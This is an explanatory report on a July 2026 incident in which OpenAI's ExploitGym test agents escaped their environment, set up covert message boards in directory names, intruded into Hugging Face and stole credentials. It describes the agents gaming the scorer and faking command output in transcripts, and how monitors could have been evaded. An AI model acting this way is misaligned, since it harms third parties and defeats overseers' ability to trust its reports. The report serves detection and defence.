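OpenAI's repairs in early July removed the first message board but didn't stop the agents from communicating. The research model had learned during training, when earlier boards were available, that other agents might be reachable through Artifactory. On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, one of its agents created a directory whose name was a message. Others found it and replied the same way.

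METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that creating these directories required only the permissions needed to install packages. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, the 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of about 550 an hour.

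Many of the directory names were long strings of capital letters in which one agent addressed another by name and asked for help, so anyone who read them would have seen that something was wrong. But a monitor looking for malicious files or forbidden connections probably wouldn't have checked the names. The rate of new directories might not have stood out either, because so many agents used the package store, though OpenAI hasn't published the normal rate.

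The agents needed a channel that still worked after the repairs, and directory names provided one. They probably weren't trying to make the board hard to find. The board made the group fragile, because anyone who found it could read the plans of hundreds of agents. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Separate groups would have been harder to dismantle, but they couldn't have shared discoveries as easily.

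### An action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first to 02:28 on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents averaged about 163 actions an hour over those 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds, but their pace varied a good deal.

| Day | Main activity | Recovered actions | Average per hour |
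|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | Escaping and setting up a command channel | 3,779 | 176 |
| Friday 10 July | Looking for a way in | 1,135 | 47 |
| Saturday 11 July | Breaking in and spreading | 7,677 | 320 |
| Sunday 12 July | Using stolen credentials | 3,892 | 162 |
| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 | Copying data and cleaning up | 1,130 | 79 |

Even Saturday's pace of one action every 11 seconds is slow for a computer. The runaway accounting agent described earlier made almost as many calls in under an hour as there were actions recovered from this entire attack. So a simple limit on speed would have been a poor way to detect these agents.

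Hugging Face could not have seen all 17,600 actions as they happened. The agents spent only about two and a half days inside its systems, according to extracts from its timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Some of the recovered actions come from logs the agents left on somebody else's hijacked code-testing service. The agents may also have taken actions that nobody recovered.

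The count of actions also understates the network traffic. A script that checks for commands every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day. If all 41 workers had run it at once, they would have made about 700,000 requests a day. That much traffic might not stand out at Hugging Face, where the workers' job is to read datasets. The destination looked normal too, because the agents had put their commands in a dataset on Hugging Face itself.

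The script's regular timing was easier to spot. A worker that processes users' datasets should fetch many different files at irregular times, but the script asked for the same file 12 times a minute. Someone who grouped requests by file would probably have noticed the pattern. The agents could have avoided this by checking once an hour at varying times, but they would have had to wait up to an hour for each command to run.

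They also passed data through other public services, including sites for sharing text and more than 100 single-use addresses on a service that records web requests. Anyone could open some of this material, but an outsider would have needed to know where to look. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on over 500 files and other items that the agents had left in public repositories.

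Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that only 56 of the recovered actions, or about 0.3%, removed data. Most of the others failed. Failed attempts are still evidence of an attack, so they should make it easier to detect, but they also make it harder for investigators to find the few steps that succeeded. The agents had also scrambled much of the data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered once they had the key to unscramble them.

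### A weekend without a page

Hugging Face found the intrusion by connecting several security signals that meant little separately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts through records from the company's security tools to separate real threats from everyday noise. Hugging Face doesn't say how many alerts the system produces or how many are false, so it is unclear how well the system would work elsewhere.

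Accounts of Hugging Face's later timeline differ on what went wrong. noze says that nobody connected the signals during the attack. Hatagale says that the system connected them but didn't raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* agrees with Hatagale. Hatagale's version also fits better with Hugging Face's statement that connecting the signals exposed the intrusion.

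The timing suggests the missed page mattered. The agents first obtained a worker's passwords at 04:38 on Saturday and ran their first command on it at 16:07. At 22:43, according to noze, a single stolen credential gave them administrator control of several clusters (groups of servers). On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. By the end of Sunday, the agents had taken about 94% of the recovered actions.

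Hugging Face now promises that a severe signal will page someone "in minutes, any day of the week", which strongly suggests that the alert had waited over the weekend. If someone had cut off the affected workers within an hour of the first command, the agents would not yet have found a key to private source code (obtained at 19:32) or one to the company's internal network (obtained at 20:18). They would still have had the passwords leaked that morning, so a fast response would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

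Hugging Face also used language models to investigate the intrusion, and says they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried were commercial ones, whose safeguards blocked the attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines.

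### Why the attacker had no name

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible, but not whose they were or which model they used. The agents had logged in with credentials that other people had accidentally made public, and had operated through the hijacked code-testing service and ordinary websites. The obvious sources of the traffic therefore belonged to people uninvolved in the attack.

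OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. After its own alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account the agents had been using. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had.

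The companies then compared records. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These clues became much more informative when OpenAI could match them with its own files. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face cut off the agents.

If a criminal group had run the same attack with an open-weight model on its own hardware, it would not have called Hugging Face to compare findings, and Hugging Face might still know little more about the attacker's identity than it did on 16 July. The company could still have detected and stopped the attack, because neither depended on knowing who was responsible.

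### Cheating the scorer

Hugging Face and the outside investigators agree that the agents wanted to cheat on the test, but differ on what the agents hoped to find. Hugging Face inferred that they were looking for ExploitGym's reference solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

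Each exercise asked the agents to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof that they had exploited a particular weakness. They already had a general method for generating flags, which they had developed within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. In fact, OpenAI hadn't set up the scorer to make that check.

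This finding is more reliable than Hugging Face's inference, because Hugging Face saw only what the agents did. It also affects how much the case reveals about hiding, because the agents put a lot of effort into deceiving the scorer and very little into avoiding people. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, whenever an agent gave a reason for tampering with its transcript, it was to fool the scorer. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

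The case is therefore a poor test of how well AI agents can hide from defenders who are looking for them. An attacker trying to avoid notice might have used fewer agents, avoided a shared message board and stopped before an outage drew attention. Those choices would have slowed the attack and made it harder for the agents to help each other. Still, these agents took few such precautions and had most of a weekend inside Hugging Face, which suggests that attackers don't always need to be careful.

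### What the complete logs reveal

OpenAI had better evidence than almost any other investigator of an attack would have, including the agents' written reasoning, in which they often discussed their plans openly. OpenAI has expanded its use of software that monitors such reasoning, and says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

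That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and gave no false-positive rate. A page would have helped only if the team had then stopped the runs, which responders chose not to do on 27 June. The method is also available only to whoever runs the model, and the victim did not run it.

Even these logs had gaps. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence in at least 96 that agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The examples were small tests, and the preparations were still visible. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record.

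Reading so much material was also difficult. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over six days they used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A company could keep a complete record of an attack and still miss it because it had no one to read the record.

Less conspicuous activity is also less likely to become public. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a private dataset and a small program that relayed their web requests. OpenAI reported this after a major intrusion led it to search its logs, and the episode might otherwise never have become public. Similarly quiet attacks by people with no reason to report them would be largely missing from any collection of known cases, so the July attack on Hugging Face can't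 show how common they are.

### Watching for results

Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, used the case to recommend which activity defenders should watch. Its main advice is not to trust everything a program does just because the program itself is approved. Hugging Face's workers were legitimate, for example, but their job didn't include stealing passwords. Elastic suggests keeping alerts on for four results, even when an approved program causes them:

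1. A program that processes data or serves web pages starts a command line or a download tool.
2. A program collects passwords or keys.
3. Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, such as to read other secrets.
4. A new program or an AI tool contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

These alerts work whether the attacker is a person or an AI. The first should produce few false alarms on a dataset worker, which rarely needs to open a command line.

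The fourth alert could have caught workers contacting a text-sharing site, but it would probably have missed those that got their commands from a dataset on Hugging Face. Elastic acknowledges that its rules don't cover every variation the agents tried, or software built to evade them. It tested its tool for connecting alerts by replaying the attack with made-up data based on public reports. The test shows how the tool organises a known attack, but not how many false alarms it would raise at a real company.

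Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent. The agents in this case repeated actions that had already worked, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and used the test's name, ExploitGym, in their searches. Elastic advises treating such signs as supporting evidence, not as sufficient reason to block activity. Better agents may not make the same mistakes, and a criminal's agent would have no reason to mention ExploitGym.

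SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". A machine account is used by a program rather than a person, and tends to repeat a small set of tasks. If an account that normally fetches datasets starts exploring the network and trying passwords, its owner has reason to suspend it, even if it takes only one action every 22 seconds.
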